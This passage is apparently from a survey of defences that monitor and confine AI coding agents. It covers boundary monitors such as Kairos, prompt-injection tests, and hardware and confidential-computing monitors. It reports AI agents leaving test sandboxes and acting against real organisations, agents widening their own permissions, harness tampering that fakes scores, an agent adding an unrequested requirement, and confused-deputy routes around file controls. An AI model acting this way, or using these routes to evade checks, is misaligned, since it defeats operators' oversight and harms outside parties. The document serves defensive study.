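The monitor releases an action that passes all three checks and defers one that fails the second or third. For example, it immediately releases a request that carries only public data to an address the developer named in the task, but defers the same request if the agent found the address in an email.

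The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it works out where the value came from by comparing text. It records the values that the agent received from trusted sources, and trusts a value in an action only if it matches one of these, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. For sensitive data, it searches the whole action for any piece of text that came from a sensitive source. This second test is broader because failing to recognise a secret may let it leak, while failing to recognise a trusted value only delays a harmless action.

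How the monitor holds an action depends on what the agent needs next. A changed file can wait in the upper layer. The proxy holds any request that would change something at an outside service and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If a request fetches information, the monitor has to allow or block it before it leaves, because the agent needs the real reply. These requests can't go through unchecked, since a web address can carry stolen data.

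An *oracle*, which can be a person, another program or a language model, makes the final decision on a deferred action. It receives the developer's task, the policy, the origin of each value and a record of what the agent has done, including after the deferral. The oracle can release actions that the monitor deferred, but not ones that the monitor refused. If the oracle rejects an action, the monitor discards the held changes and held requests, and tells the agent about the rejection. It has to tell the agent because it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context, and the model might otherwise carry on as if the action had succeeded.

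### A planted repository hook

The paper's example shows why waiting can help. Alice asks her agent to set up a code repository, and the agent reads a setup guide written by an attacker, Eve. The guide includes a *pre-commit hook*, a script that the version-control program Git runs each time someone records a change. (Unlike the hooks in earlier sections, this one belongs to the repository and has nothing to do with the harness.)

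1. The agent writes the hook into the project folder. Its text came from an untrusted guide, so the monitor defers the write and keeps it in the upper layer.
2. The agent carries on and records a change. Git runs the hook inside the microVM.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to an outside address, and the monitor refuses the request.
4. The oracle reviews the hook together with the attempted theft and rejects it. The monitor throws away the upper layer, and Alice's real folder never contains the hook.

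A monitor that had to decide at step 1 would have had no good option. Refusing all hooks would have broken ordinary setups, because many projects have legitimate ones. If the monitor had allowed this hook, the hook would have stayed in the repository even if the monitor then stopped the theft, and it could have run again later on Alice's own computer, outside the microVM.

The example depends on Eve's hook misbehaving promptly. If the hook waited a week, it would do nothing suspicious before the task ended, and the oracle would have to decide based only on the hook's text and origin. A shorter wait could also be enough, because the prototype holds only one group of uncertain actions at a time and must decide on that group when a new one needs holding. The example also depends on an operator rule against sending keys out. Under the general checks alone, the monitor would defer the request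 at step 3 instead of refusing it.

PocketOS is a harder case for Kairos because there was no attacker. Suppose the operator lists the hosting provider as a trusted source, and the agent gets the volume's identifier from the provider. Every value in the deletion request then has a trusted origin, and none contains a secret. The monitor would release the request unless a rule prohibited deleting production volumes. Checking where values came from is a good way to catch an attacker's address or command, but it doesn't catch an agent that picks the wrong item from a trusted list.

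### Security and usefulness in tests

The main test used AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases with an injected attack. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 served as the oracle. Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. *Benign utility*, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, was 85.1 per cent with Kairos and 82.7 per cent without any defence. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so this small difference is not evidence that the monitor improved the agent.

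Two earlier defences illustrate the trade-off. Progent restricts tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL has the agent follow a program generated from the task, under rules about where data may flow.

| Defence on AgentDojo (GPT-4.1 agent) | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
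| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The researchers also tested a strict setting in which the monitor refused every action it would normally defer. Attacks succeeded about as often, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. The fixed checks therefore provided nearly all the security, while deferral and the oracle allowed the agent to complete ordinary tasks that the strict setting blocked. This is reassuring for operators who worry about relying on a language model. In ordinary runs, the monitor released 83 per cent of actions without consulting the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one action.

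The results were worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent has to plan its steps as it goes. Successful attacks fell from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but under attack the agent completed only 37.1 per cent of tasks, compared with a published figure of 55.5 per cent for an undefended agent. Later steps often needed the result of an action that the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. A coding agent that works for hours would probably have many actions held.

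When an attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, the attack success rate was 8.8 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. The attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, so one that knew the oracle's design might do better.

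None of these attack tests used the microVM. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and have no real boundary, so the researchers used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor. The adapter supplied the tool's name, and the policy stated which argument held the destination. At a real boundary the monitor receives only a file path or a web request, so some rules cannot be written and more decisions go to the oracle. The 2.7 per cent therefore measures Kairos's decision method with better information than it would have in use. The researchers ran the real file and network channels only to measure delay, which was about two milliseconds per operation.

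### A guarantee and a judgement

The paper distinguishes *confinement* from *authorization*. Confinement means that every effect leaving the microVM passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. The design guarantees confinement however the agent behaves, if certain assumptions hold. Authorization means that the monitor releases only the effects it should. The paper does not guarantee authorization and relies on tests for it.

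| Property | Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The monitored channels are the only ways out | An action takes effect with no check and no record |
| Confinement | The host, the hypervisor and the monitor are sound and out of the attacker's reach | The agent escapes or takes over the monitor |
| Confinement | The company that supplies the model doesn't help the attacker | Data leaves through the connection to the model, which the monitor logs but never blocks |
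| Authorization | The operator has listed the right trusted sources and sensitive data | A harmful value passes as trusted, or a secret as public |
| Authorization | The agent doesn't disguise values to hide their origin | A secret in encoded form passes as ordinary data |
| Authorization | An attacker's value doesn't happen to match a trusted one | The monitor gives the attacker's value the same standing |
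| Authorization | The oracle is honest, though it may make mistakes | A misled oracle can release any deferred action |

Authorization also requires everything confinement requires. The paper leaves out hidden signalling channels, attacks that only stop the agent from working, and harm caused by the text of the agent's answer. An operator who runs the model inside the microVM can drop the assumption about the model's supplier.

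Kairos's authorization suits the injection case best of the four cases of rising severity. The researchers assume that an injected agent follows its instructions fully but doesn't re-encode a stolen key to get it past the monitor. An agent with full privileges could re-encode the key. Confinement would still force the encoded key through the proxy, but the monitor would release it if the destination was permitted, leaving the operator with a complete record of the theft but no protection against it. To guard against this, the operator has to keep all secrets out of the microVM or permit almost no destinations.

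### Open routes in the 2026 test environments

The assumption that there is no other way out holds only if the operator has configured the network correctly. In 2026, several organisations that test AI models learned how easily it can be false.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used a previously unknown software vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then entered production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. They did not need a flaw in the sandbox to get out, because the environment was already connected to the internet.

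The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company knew until the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

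OpenAI reported a similar incident, in which a model attacked a real website from a test environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular acknowledges in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that it "unintentionally" gave the models access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release model tests.

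These incidents resemble a common-cause failure in which the shared cause was a belief that the environment was sealed. Because Anthropic and Irregular believed this, they had little reason to check the connection or watch the exercises live. Anthropic concedes that an exercise with only fictional targets can seem low-risk. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to run cybersecurity tests with no internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model, keep the key for that connection outside the environment, and confirm this configuration before every test. Anthropic also wants a monitor that can end a run in progress, and prompts that state what a model must not access instead of asserting that it has no access.

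The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the network open in a cybersecurity exercise it ran in virtual machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

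AISI's virtual machines held as barriers, and no agent tried to break out of them. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it hadn't revisited that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had no monitor designed to follow the exercise in real time. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Mistakes in the instructions made things worse by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits.

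Checking the network before each run would have exposed the connection in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was intended. AISI needed a monitor on that connection that could distinguish downloading a tool from submitting code to a stranger's project. A Kairos-style proxy could at least have held such submissions for review, because they change something at an outside service. The proxy would have been less useful in Anthropic's case if the mistake had also left a route around it.

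An operator also can't count on the agent to notice an open boundary and stop. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

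The same investigation gives some support to monitors that receive only what crosses the boundary. Anthropic replayed the incidents to a monitor that reads transcripts after a run. With access to Mythos 5's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. With only the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. But in the run of an unreleased research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing real harm. The actions alone looked like a normal exercise. An operator could run such a monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning and respond to an alarm from either, but this would produce more false alarms.

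## Monitors on separate hardware

A boundary monitor such as Kairos runs on the same processor as the agent, so an agent that finds a flaw in the hypervisor can take over the monitor along with the host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incident reviews in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, and audits in which some agents had disabled monitoring and altered logs.

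A monitor on separate hardware can keep working even then, as long as the agent can't get across the connection between the two machines.

### What the two machines still share

The connection between the host and the monitor's hardware may allow very little access or a lot. BlueField-3, a programmable network card from NVIDIA, has 16 processor cores, its own memory and its own copy of Linux. But the host can log in to the card over SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, according to *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on a system for filtering particle-physics data on the card. If the agent can read the login key, running the monitor on the card's separate processor gives it very little protection.

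A separate card and its host can still share several of the items in the earlier table. The card usually draws its power from the host. Its firmware, the low-level software built into a device, may come from the same maker and in the same update as the host's. Administrators often use the same management network and logins for the card and the host.

Policy is the easiest shared item to forget, because moving a monitor to separate hardware doesn't correct a rule that allows too much.

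### Copilot

Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) built an early monitor of this kind, *Copilot* (unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name), to detect *rootkits*. Intruders install rootkits to hide on a machine they already control. The more advanced ones alter the kernel so that it gives false answers to every program on the machine, including programs that look for rootkits.

Copilot ran on a card in one of the host's expansion slots. Such cards can read the host's memory directly, without help from its processor or kernel. The card worked as follows:

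1. While the host was presumed clean, the card read the kernel's program code, the code of its loaded modules (add-ons such as device drivers) and the table of system calls. It computed a hash of each, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
2. Every 30 seconds, it read the same memory and computed the hashes again.
3. If a hash had changed, it sent a report over a separate cable to a laptop, where an administrator decided whether the cause was a rootkit or something legitimate, such as a new driver.

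The card needed physical addresses to find the right memory, but the kernel's records use virtual ones, so the card had to translate them itself. For most of the kernel, the two differ by a fixed amount, which the card subtracted. For modules loaded later, it read the kernel's translation tables and did the lookup that the processor would normally do.

Petroni and colleagues installed 12 real rootkits, and Copilot detected each one within 30 seconds. Ten of the rootkits replaced entries in the system call table, the only table of its kind that Copilot checked. A rootkit that altered one of the kernel's many other tables might have gone unnoticed.

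Checking every 30 seconds reduced a busy web server's throughput by 0.84 per cent. At 5-second intervals the loss was 3.8 per cent, and with continuous checking it was 13.5 per cent, probably because the card and the host competed for memory and for the connection between them.

The card could reject any attempt by the host to reconfigure it. An intruder could still stop the card by resetting every device on the host's internal connection or by switching the host off. The laptop therefore also raised an alarm if reports stopped arriving.

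### Why periodic checks are not complete mediation

Copilot inspected the effects of actions that had already happened. It couldn't pause the host's processor or read its registers, so it couldn't prevent anything from running.

It could also miss a brief change. If an intruder alters the kernel for *d* seconds at a random moment and the monitor checks every *T* seconds, the chance of catching the change is *d*/*T*, as long as *d* is shorter than *T*. A monitor that checks every 30 seconds has a 10 per cent chance of catching a three-second change. Varying the interval at random stops an intruder from timing changes to fall between checks, but the chance of catching a brief change made at a random moment stays about the same unless the average interval changes.

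Petroni and colleagues considered checking every 30 seconds very cautious, because intruders typically break in and return days or weeks later. Agents work faster, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. But more frequent checks wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent didn't need to modify the kernel. Copilot would have found the same hashes before and after the deletion.

### From snapshots to events

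*KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) deals with brief changes by watching the memory bus, the wiring that carries data between processor and memory. Its hardware picks out every write to a chosen set of addresses, ignores writes of approved values, and passes the rest to a separate processor for checking.

The KI-Mon paper describes a test on a rootkit that loads as a kernel module and immediately removes itself from the kernel's list of modules. KI-Mon caught the rootkit in all 100 trials. A monitor that took 1,000 snapshots of the list a second caught it in 4 of 100 trials, and taking snapshots as fast as the hardware allowed, over 10,000 a second, raised the number caught to 70.

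The system routinely loads and unloads drivers, so a write to the list isn't suspicious in itself. When a new module appears, KI-Mon records a hash of its code, waits 30 milliseconds, and looks for the module in the list. If the module is missing but its code is still in memory, it has been hidden from the list.

The prototype ran at 50 MHz and could follow only eight regions of memory. It queued up to 16 events and dropped new ones when the queue was full, so an attacker might be able to hide an important write by filling the queue with others first. Modern processors keep many writes in their caches and send them to memory later or not at all, so the monitor had to sit very close to the processor, and an operator can't add it to a finished server with a plug-in card.

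In *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring*, Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2017) took a different approach at HP. They modified firmware that runs with more privilege than the kernel so that it sent messages to a separate processor. It sent one at the start and end of each function, before each call whose destination is computed at run time, and whenever certain registers needed checking. The processor compared these messages with the firmware's expected behavior. If a function was about to return somewhere other than to its caller, for example, someone had probably diverted the firmware.

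In tests on simulated hardware, the monitor detected all four attacks that the researchers modelled on published vulnerabilities, with no false alarms. The added delay stayed within the 150 microseconds that Intel considers acceptable for this firmware.

Self-reporting narrows the semantic gap because the sender can describe steps that leave no trace in memory, but it also makes the monitor depend on the sender. Chevalier and colleagues' design requires the firmware to be genuine when it starts and unchangeable afterwards, and its channel accepts messages only from that firmware. A coding agent's harness could report its tool calls to a separate processor in the same way, but the harness is much harder to keep unchanged than the firmware. A compromised harness could send false reports to the processor, as it could to a model gateway.

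### Hardware that can stop an effect

Copilot, KI-Mon and the HP monitor raise alarms. Hardware can stop an action only if the action must pass through it or needs something the hardware controls.

A separate network card can drop a request if all the machine's traffic goes through it. A *signing device* stores a private key that never leaves it, and the service accepts certain requests only if they are signed with that key. A power cut-off cuts the machine's power when a person commands it or another monitor raises an alarm. The table shows how each device applies to things the coding agent might do.

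| What the agent does | Network card | Signing device | Power cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over the host's kernel | Can't prevent it, but still controls the traffic | Can't prevent it, but still controls the key | Stops the machine once something raises an alarm |
| Reads the production token from its file | Can't prevent it | Leaves no usable token to find, if the provider requires signatures | Can't prevent it |
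| Sends the deletion request with curl | Blocks it, if the card can decrypt the request and a rule forbids it | Blocks it, if the device checks what it signs | Helps only if it acts before the request leaves |
| Leaves a script that sends the deletion an hour later | Blocks it on the same conditions | Blocks it on the same conditions | Works if someone notices within the hour |
| Pushes code that makes the deployment job delete the volume | Helps only if it blocks the push | Helps only if the job needs the device's signature too | Fails if the job runs elsewhere |
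| Deletes unsaved work in the project folder | Can't prevent it, unless the files are on another machine | Can't prevent it | Saves only what the agent hasn't yet deleted |

A signing device that signs whatever it receives would sign the deletion too. To prevent that, the device has to check the full request against a rule, or have a screen and a button so that a person can read the request and approve it. The provider also has to support signed requests. If the provider accepts a bare token, as Railway did, the operator would instead have to keep the token only on a proxy that runs on separate hardware.

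The power cut-off is the crudest of the three and the easiest to verify, because it doesn't have to interpret requests. It is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, and it can't recall a request that has already been sent. It makes more sense when an agent has taken over its host and is still active, because every other control on that machine is then suspect.

### Programmable network cards

Large cloud companies already use network cards to keep security functions away from the host's software. *SADRA* (2026) names Amazon's Nitro and NVIDIA's BlueField as examples, and argues that such a card can have two of Anderson's three properties, because it checks every request to another machine and the host can't alter its checks. The third property, being small enough to verify, depends on what runs on the card. A fixed set of checks built into the card's circuits might be small enough, but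 a monitor that relies on a full copy of Linux, which BlueField-3 runs, is much less likely to be.

Whether the card checks every request also depends on its settings. *SkimROOT* describes two modes for BlueField-3. In one, all the host's traffic goes through the card's software, which can change or drop it. In the other, the card acts as a separate server and doesn't mediate the host's traffic, which can reach the host without passing through that software.

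Some servers have other network connections. WWT, which builds systems for businesses, says that traffic on InfiniBand, a network that links machines in AI training clusters, doesn't pass through the newer BlueField-4. NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 can configure and monitor a server's other network cards without relying on the host's processor. That would prevent the host from changing the cards' settings, but it doesn't mean that BlueField-4 inspects every request they carry.

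In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an Open Agent Safety Platform that combines software controls with monitoring in hardware. Its hardware layer, Sentry, extends OpenShell's controls to the BlueField card. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds", and on its product page the company adds that it does so even if the host is compromised. Related software includes Vault for file access, Flow for network traffic, and Argus, which inspects the host's memory much as Copilot did. NVIDIA says the card enforces file and network rules at up to 800 gigabits a second.

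These claims come from the seller, and a buyer should ask which event the milliseconds are counted from. Cutting off an agent quickly after an alarm is useful, but an action that matches no rule never triggers the alarm.

Some independent measurements of the cards exist, but not for this use. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) ran communication software on a BlueField-3 and found that other memory-heavy work on the card slowed the software by 17 per cent. A monitor that inspects a lot of traffic might compete with the card's other jobs in the same way.

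One company may also supply the GPUs, the network card and OpenShell, a point Schilling (2026) makes in the headline *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"). A separate card gives the monitor its own processor, but a faulty release from that company could still affect both the monitor and the agent.

### Confidential computing

With *confidential computing*, the processor stops the host and the hypervisor from reading or changing a virtual machine's memory. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version, intended mainly for customers who don't want to trust a cloud company with their data.

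Whether a confidential virtual machine helps monitoring depends on which program runs inside it. A monitor inside one can survive a compromised host. If the operator puts only the agent inside, a monitor on the host can no longer read the agent's memory, so checks like Livewire's stop working. If both run in the same virtual machine, the agent can attack the monitor as it could on any shared machine.

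Airlock runs the agent in one confidential virtual machine and OpenShell's supervisor in another. The agent's machine has just two devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine operates both. Firmware beneath the hypervisor prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else, and nobody can change that setting once it is set. The real credentials stay with the supervisor. An agent that takes over its own kernel therefore still has to send every request for a file or a connection to the supervisor's machine.

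This design only partly separates the monitor from the agent, because both virtual machines run on one processor and depend on the same firmware. A flaw in the processor or firmware could expose the monitor. The operator must also trust all the software in the supervisor's machine, including a Linux kernel. The host still decides when each machine runs and could pause the supervisor, though the agent would then lose access to its files and network too. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, attacks that only stop the system from working, and misuse of services that the rules permit. They suggest moving the supervisor's checks to a network card as future work, and warn that such a design must leave the agent no path around the card.

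The researchers tested Airlock with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Across 12 tasks, each repeated six times, the average time rose 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so they used a small development board that imitates those features in software. They measured delay, but didn't include attacks or check whether the agent's answers were right.

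No published evaluation appears to have tested whether a language-model agent can defeat or evade a monitor on separate hardware. The security results for Copilot, KI-Mon and the HP monitor all come from conventional attacks on kernels or firmware.

### Attestation

A monitor in a confidential virtual machine is useful to other people only if they can confirm that it is there. *Attestation* gives them a signed statement of what software is running:

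1. As the virtual machine starts, the firmware computes a hash of its initial contents, such as the kernel and its start-up settings.
2. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a random number.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash and the number, with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The person checking compares the hash with the expected one. The number shows that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one.

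In Airlock, the statement also covers the rule that the agent's machine can communicate only with the supervisor's. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that accepts a request only after verifying that it came from an agent confined in this way. A hosting provider could do the same before deleting a production volume. A token found on a developer's laptop then wouldn't be enough to delete the volume, because the laptop couldn't produce the statement.

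But the statement describes only the software that started. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has taken it over since. For example, a genuine monitor with a rule that allows every deletion would pass the check.

### Confidential GPUs

If the monitor is a language model, it will probably need a GPU, which the operator may also want to protect. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend a confidential virtual machine's protection to the model and its prompts.

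*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in the subject. When running a model, the overhead was about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Training on eight GPUs had an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent.

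Nearly all of the slowdown came from communication. Sending the GPU one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, and a model may need to send hundreds of pieces for each step. In a synthetic test, protection made each step 2.41 times as long when about 181 pieces were sent separately, but 1.04 times as long when they were bundled together. Earlier research summarised in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also identified transfers between the processor and GPU as an important source of delay.

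Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed that the protection works. Even if it works perfectly, it protects the model from the people who run the machine but doesn't limit what the model does. An agent whose model runs on a confidential GPU can still send its harness a command to delete the database.

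## Protecting the monitor's rules, records and updates from the agent

A monitor on its own processor still enforces whatever its rule file contains. If the coding agent can write to that file, it can give itself permission to delete the production volume without touching the monitor's memory, process or hardware. An operator therefore has to find out who and what can change each file the monitor depends on.

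### Five ways to change a monitor without attacking it

Suppose the company runs its monitor as a separate process under a separate account, so the agent can't stop it. The agent may still be able to write to five things that determine what the monitor does or what people later learn from it.

| What the agent can write | What it could do in the running example | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|
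| Policy file | Add the production volume to the list it may delete | Another account owns the file, and the monitor accepts only signed versions |
| Start-up files | Make the next session start without the monitor | An administrator's account owns the files that start it |
| Dependencies | Replace a library so that the monitor's check always passes | The monitor has its own libraries, at fixed versions, in a folder the agent can't write to |
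| Logs | Remove the entry for the deletion | Another machine keeps a copy and accepts only new entries |
| Source code | Slip an exception into a larger change and wait for the next release | A person approves each change by a route the agent can't use |

The simplest of these protections is to keep the rules in a file that only an administrator can edit. In Claude Code, an administrator can put a policy file in a system folder. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, a developer's own settings can't loosen most of the rules in that file. A developer with administrator rights can still edit it, and so can an agent that can use those rights.

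A company can also have Claude Code fetch its policy over the network, but Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". For example, Claude Code skips the fetch if the developer's shell sets a different address for Anthropic's API. An agent that can edit the shell's start-up file could add that setting, and the next session would not fetch the company's policy.

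Codex protects some of these files even inside a project folder that the agent may otherwise change. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its default sandbox makes the .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only. Git keeps its hooks in .git, and they run later, possibly outside the sandbox.

A *signed policy* helps when the policy file has to pass through places the agent can write to. An administrator signs each version with a private key kept on another machine, and the monitor checks the signature with the matching public key. The agent can damage the file but can't produce a valid new one. The agent could still restore an older signed version with looser rules, so each version needs a number, and the monitor must reject any version numbered lower than the last one it accepted. The agent must also be unable to replace the public key or the stored number.

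Dependencies are easy to overlook because installing packages is a normal part of a coding agent's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that installs a package can then do anything the package can do. If the monitor loads libraries from the folder where the package is installed, the package can change the monitor too.

### Ordinary requests that loosen the limits

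An agent can weaken its monitor without intending to attack it. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a new file in the home folder. The agent wasn't allowed to write there, so it extended its own write permissions to cover the folder and then created the file.

They then tested how often this happens. Twelve of their requests could lead the agent to change a protected setting, six by naming the change and six by describing only what the user wanted. Without protection, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases. When a user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, the agent opened its interface to the local network in five of six attempts.

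Prompt instructions worked reliably only when their wording matched the request. A ban that listed the protected settings by name stopped every request that used those names, but the agent still changed a setting in 10 of 36 cases where the user described only a goal. A ban that described the forbidden effects worked better on requests that described a goal than on requests that named a setting. With both bans in place, the agent still changed a setting in 4 of 36 cases.

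Hossain and Mahmud also put a check in the tool that saves settings. Across 167 cases with two models, the agent attempted a protected change in 65, and the check blocked every attempt. But the check covers only that tool, so an agent with a shell can bypass it by rewriting the settings file directly, and the agent they tested was allowed to turn on a shell for itself. A coding agent has a shell from the start, so its operator needs to use file ownership to protect the settings.

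Many teams rely on a written rules file in the repository. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested one on four coding agents, alongside a gate that enforced the limits. The agents tried to break the limits in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, too few attempts to show that the file helped. One agent did worse with the file, passing 67.7 per cent of the hidden tests instead of 99.0 per cent, because it added a requirement nobody had asked for.

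### Agents that maintain their own tools

The agent sometimes has a good reason to edit the source code of the monitor that restrains it. For example, a developer might ask it to fix a false alarm.

Several such changes together can do more harm than a reviewer would expect from any one of them. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a tool write access, and finally removes the approval step for that tool. They call this pattern *progressive envelope degradation*. A reviewer who reads each change by itself may approve all three, so someone should occasionally compare the current version with the last one a person examined in full.

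In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined published records from five systems that try to improve by rewriting their own harness. They used a language model to search for changes that faked an improvement or broke a safeguard, such as one that overwrote a measured accuracy with a perfect score. The model flagged at least one such change in 18 per cent of one system's iterations and 85 per cent of another's. Some of these changes remained in later versions.

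Those rates are rough because the model misjudged about a tenth of the edits in a test with known answers. The five systems were also built to raise a score, which gives an agent more reason to tamper than a request to fix a bug. But an attacker could also give an agent a reason to tamper. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites research in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks in later work.

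*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a workable division. The agent may rewrite its own instructions, but it can't edit the tests that judge the new version, the gate that admits it or the record of what passed. For the company's monitor, the same division could work as follows:

1. The agent pushes its proposed change to a separate branch, using a token that can't merge code or alter the repository's rules.
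2. Someone other than the person who asked for the change reads it on a machine the agent doesn't control.
3. The approval applies to that exact text, and any later edit cancels it.
4. A build job that the agent can't edit produces the new version, and the monitor's account installs it.

These protections can fail if the agent runs under the developer's account and can use the developer's GitHub token, because it can then approve the change in the developer's name. A click in the agent's chat window is also weak evidence of approval, because the agent's software records it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which the agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorization server has no record of granting permission to send it.

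### What the second approval costs

GitHub already applies part of this arrangement to its coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

In a team of two, one developer's holiday then stops every change to the monitor. If the monitor's files change twice a week and each review takes 20 minutes, reading the changes takes about 35 hours a year, and waiting for the reviewer probably takes longer. The team can limit this by keeping the monitor in a small repository of its own, so that ordinary changes to the web application don't need the extra approval.

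A developer who works alone has no second reviewer, but can approve changes from a separate device, with an account the agent has never used. This at least prevents the agent from approving its own changes. It doesn't catch the developer's mistakes, but waiting a day before installing a change gives the developer another chance to notice them.

Since September 2026, a team can also count Copilot's review as one of the required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this is off by default and that administrators choose which files Copilot may approve. A team that turns it on should exclude the monitor's files, or one language model may approve another's change to the program that restrains them both.

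### The compiler may read the file, but the agent may not

File ownership stops the agent from acting directly, but the agent may still be able to get another program to act for it. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, found this while using Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's source files contain a research group's unpublished or licensed models. The compiler must read these files to build the program, but if the agent reads them, their text goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

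The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same account, so the available controls can't distinguish the compiler from the agent. Roy listed fifteen ways the text could reach the agent and checked each against the harness's permission rules and its sandbox.

| Which control covers it | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Printing the file with an ordinary command |
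| Sandbox only | 7 | Reading the file from a one-line Python program |
| Permission rules only | 1 | Using the harness's built-in tool for reading files |
| Neither | 5 | Running the compiler in a mode that prints the file |

The other four uncovered routes were a build recipe that prints the file, Git's copy of an earlier version, a hook script and a local tool server. In each case the agent uses a program the rules already permit. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own permissions to act for a party that lacks them.

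Roy worked out most of the table from the rules and Anthropic's documentation. Only two routes were tried, and the harness blocked both. The table therefore shows which routes the rules can cover in one installation, but not how often an attack would succeed.

One partial remedy is a *broker*, a program under a second account that holds the protected files, runs a fixed build and returns only what the agent needs. But a compiler's error message quotes the line it rejects, so how much leaks depends on how the broker filters its replies. If it returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can't use the error messages to correct its work. A person also has to maintain the build recipe, because an agent that could edit the recipe could make the build print the protected files.

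Roy does not solve the main problem. A complete solution would check, whenever a program opens a file, which program will use the contents. It would also prevent the agent from gaining access just by starting an approved program, and Roy found no existing system that does this. It would also limit what the approved program gives back, but Roy has no method for enforcing that limit. The compiler route remains available in Roy's own setup, which isn't meant to withstand a hostile agent.

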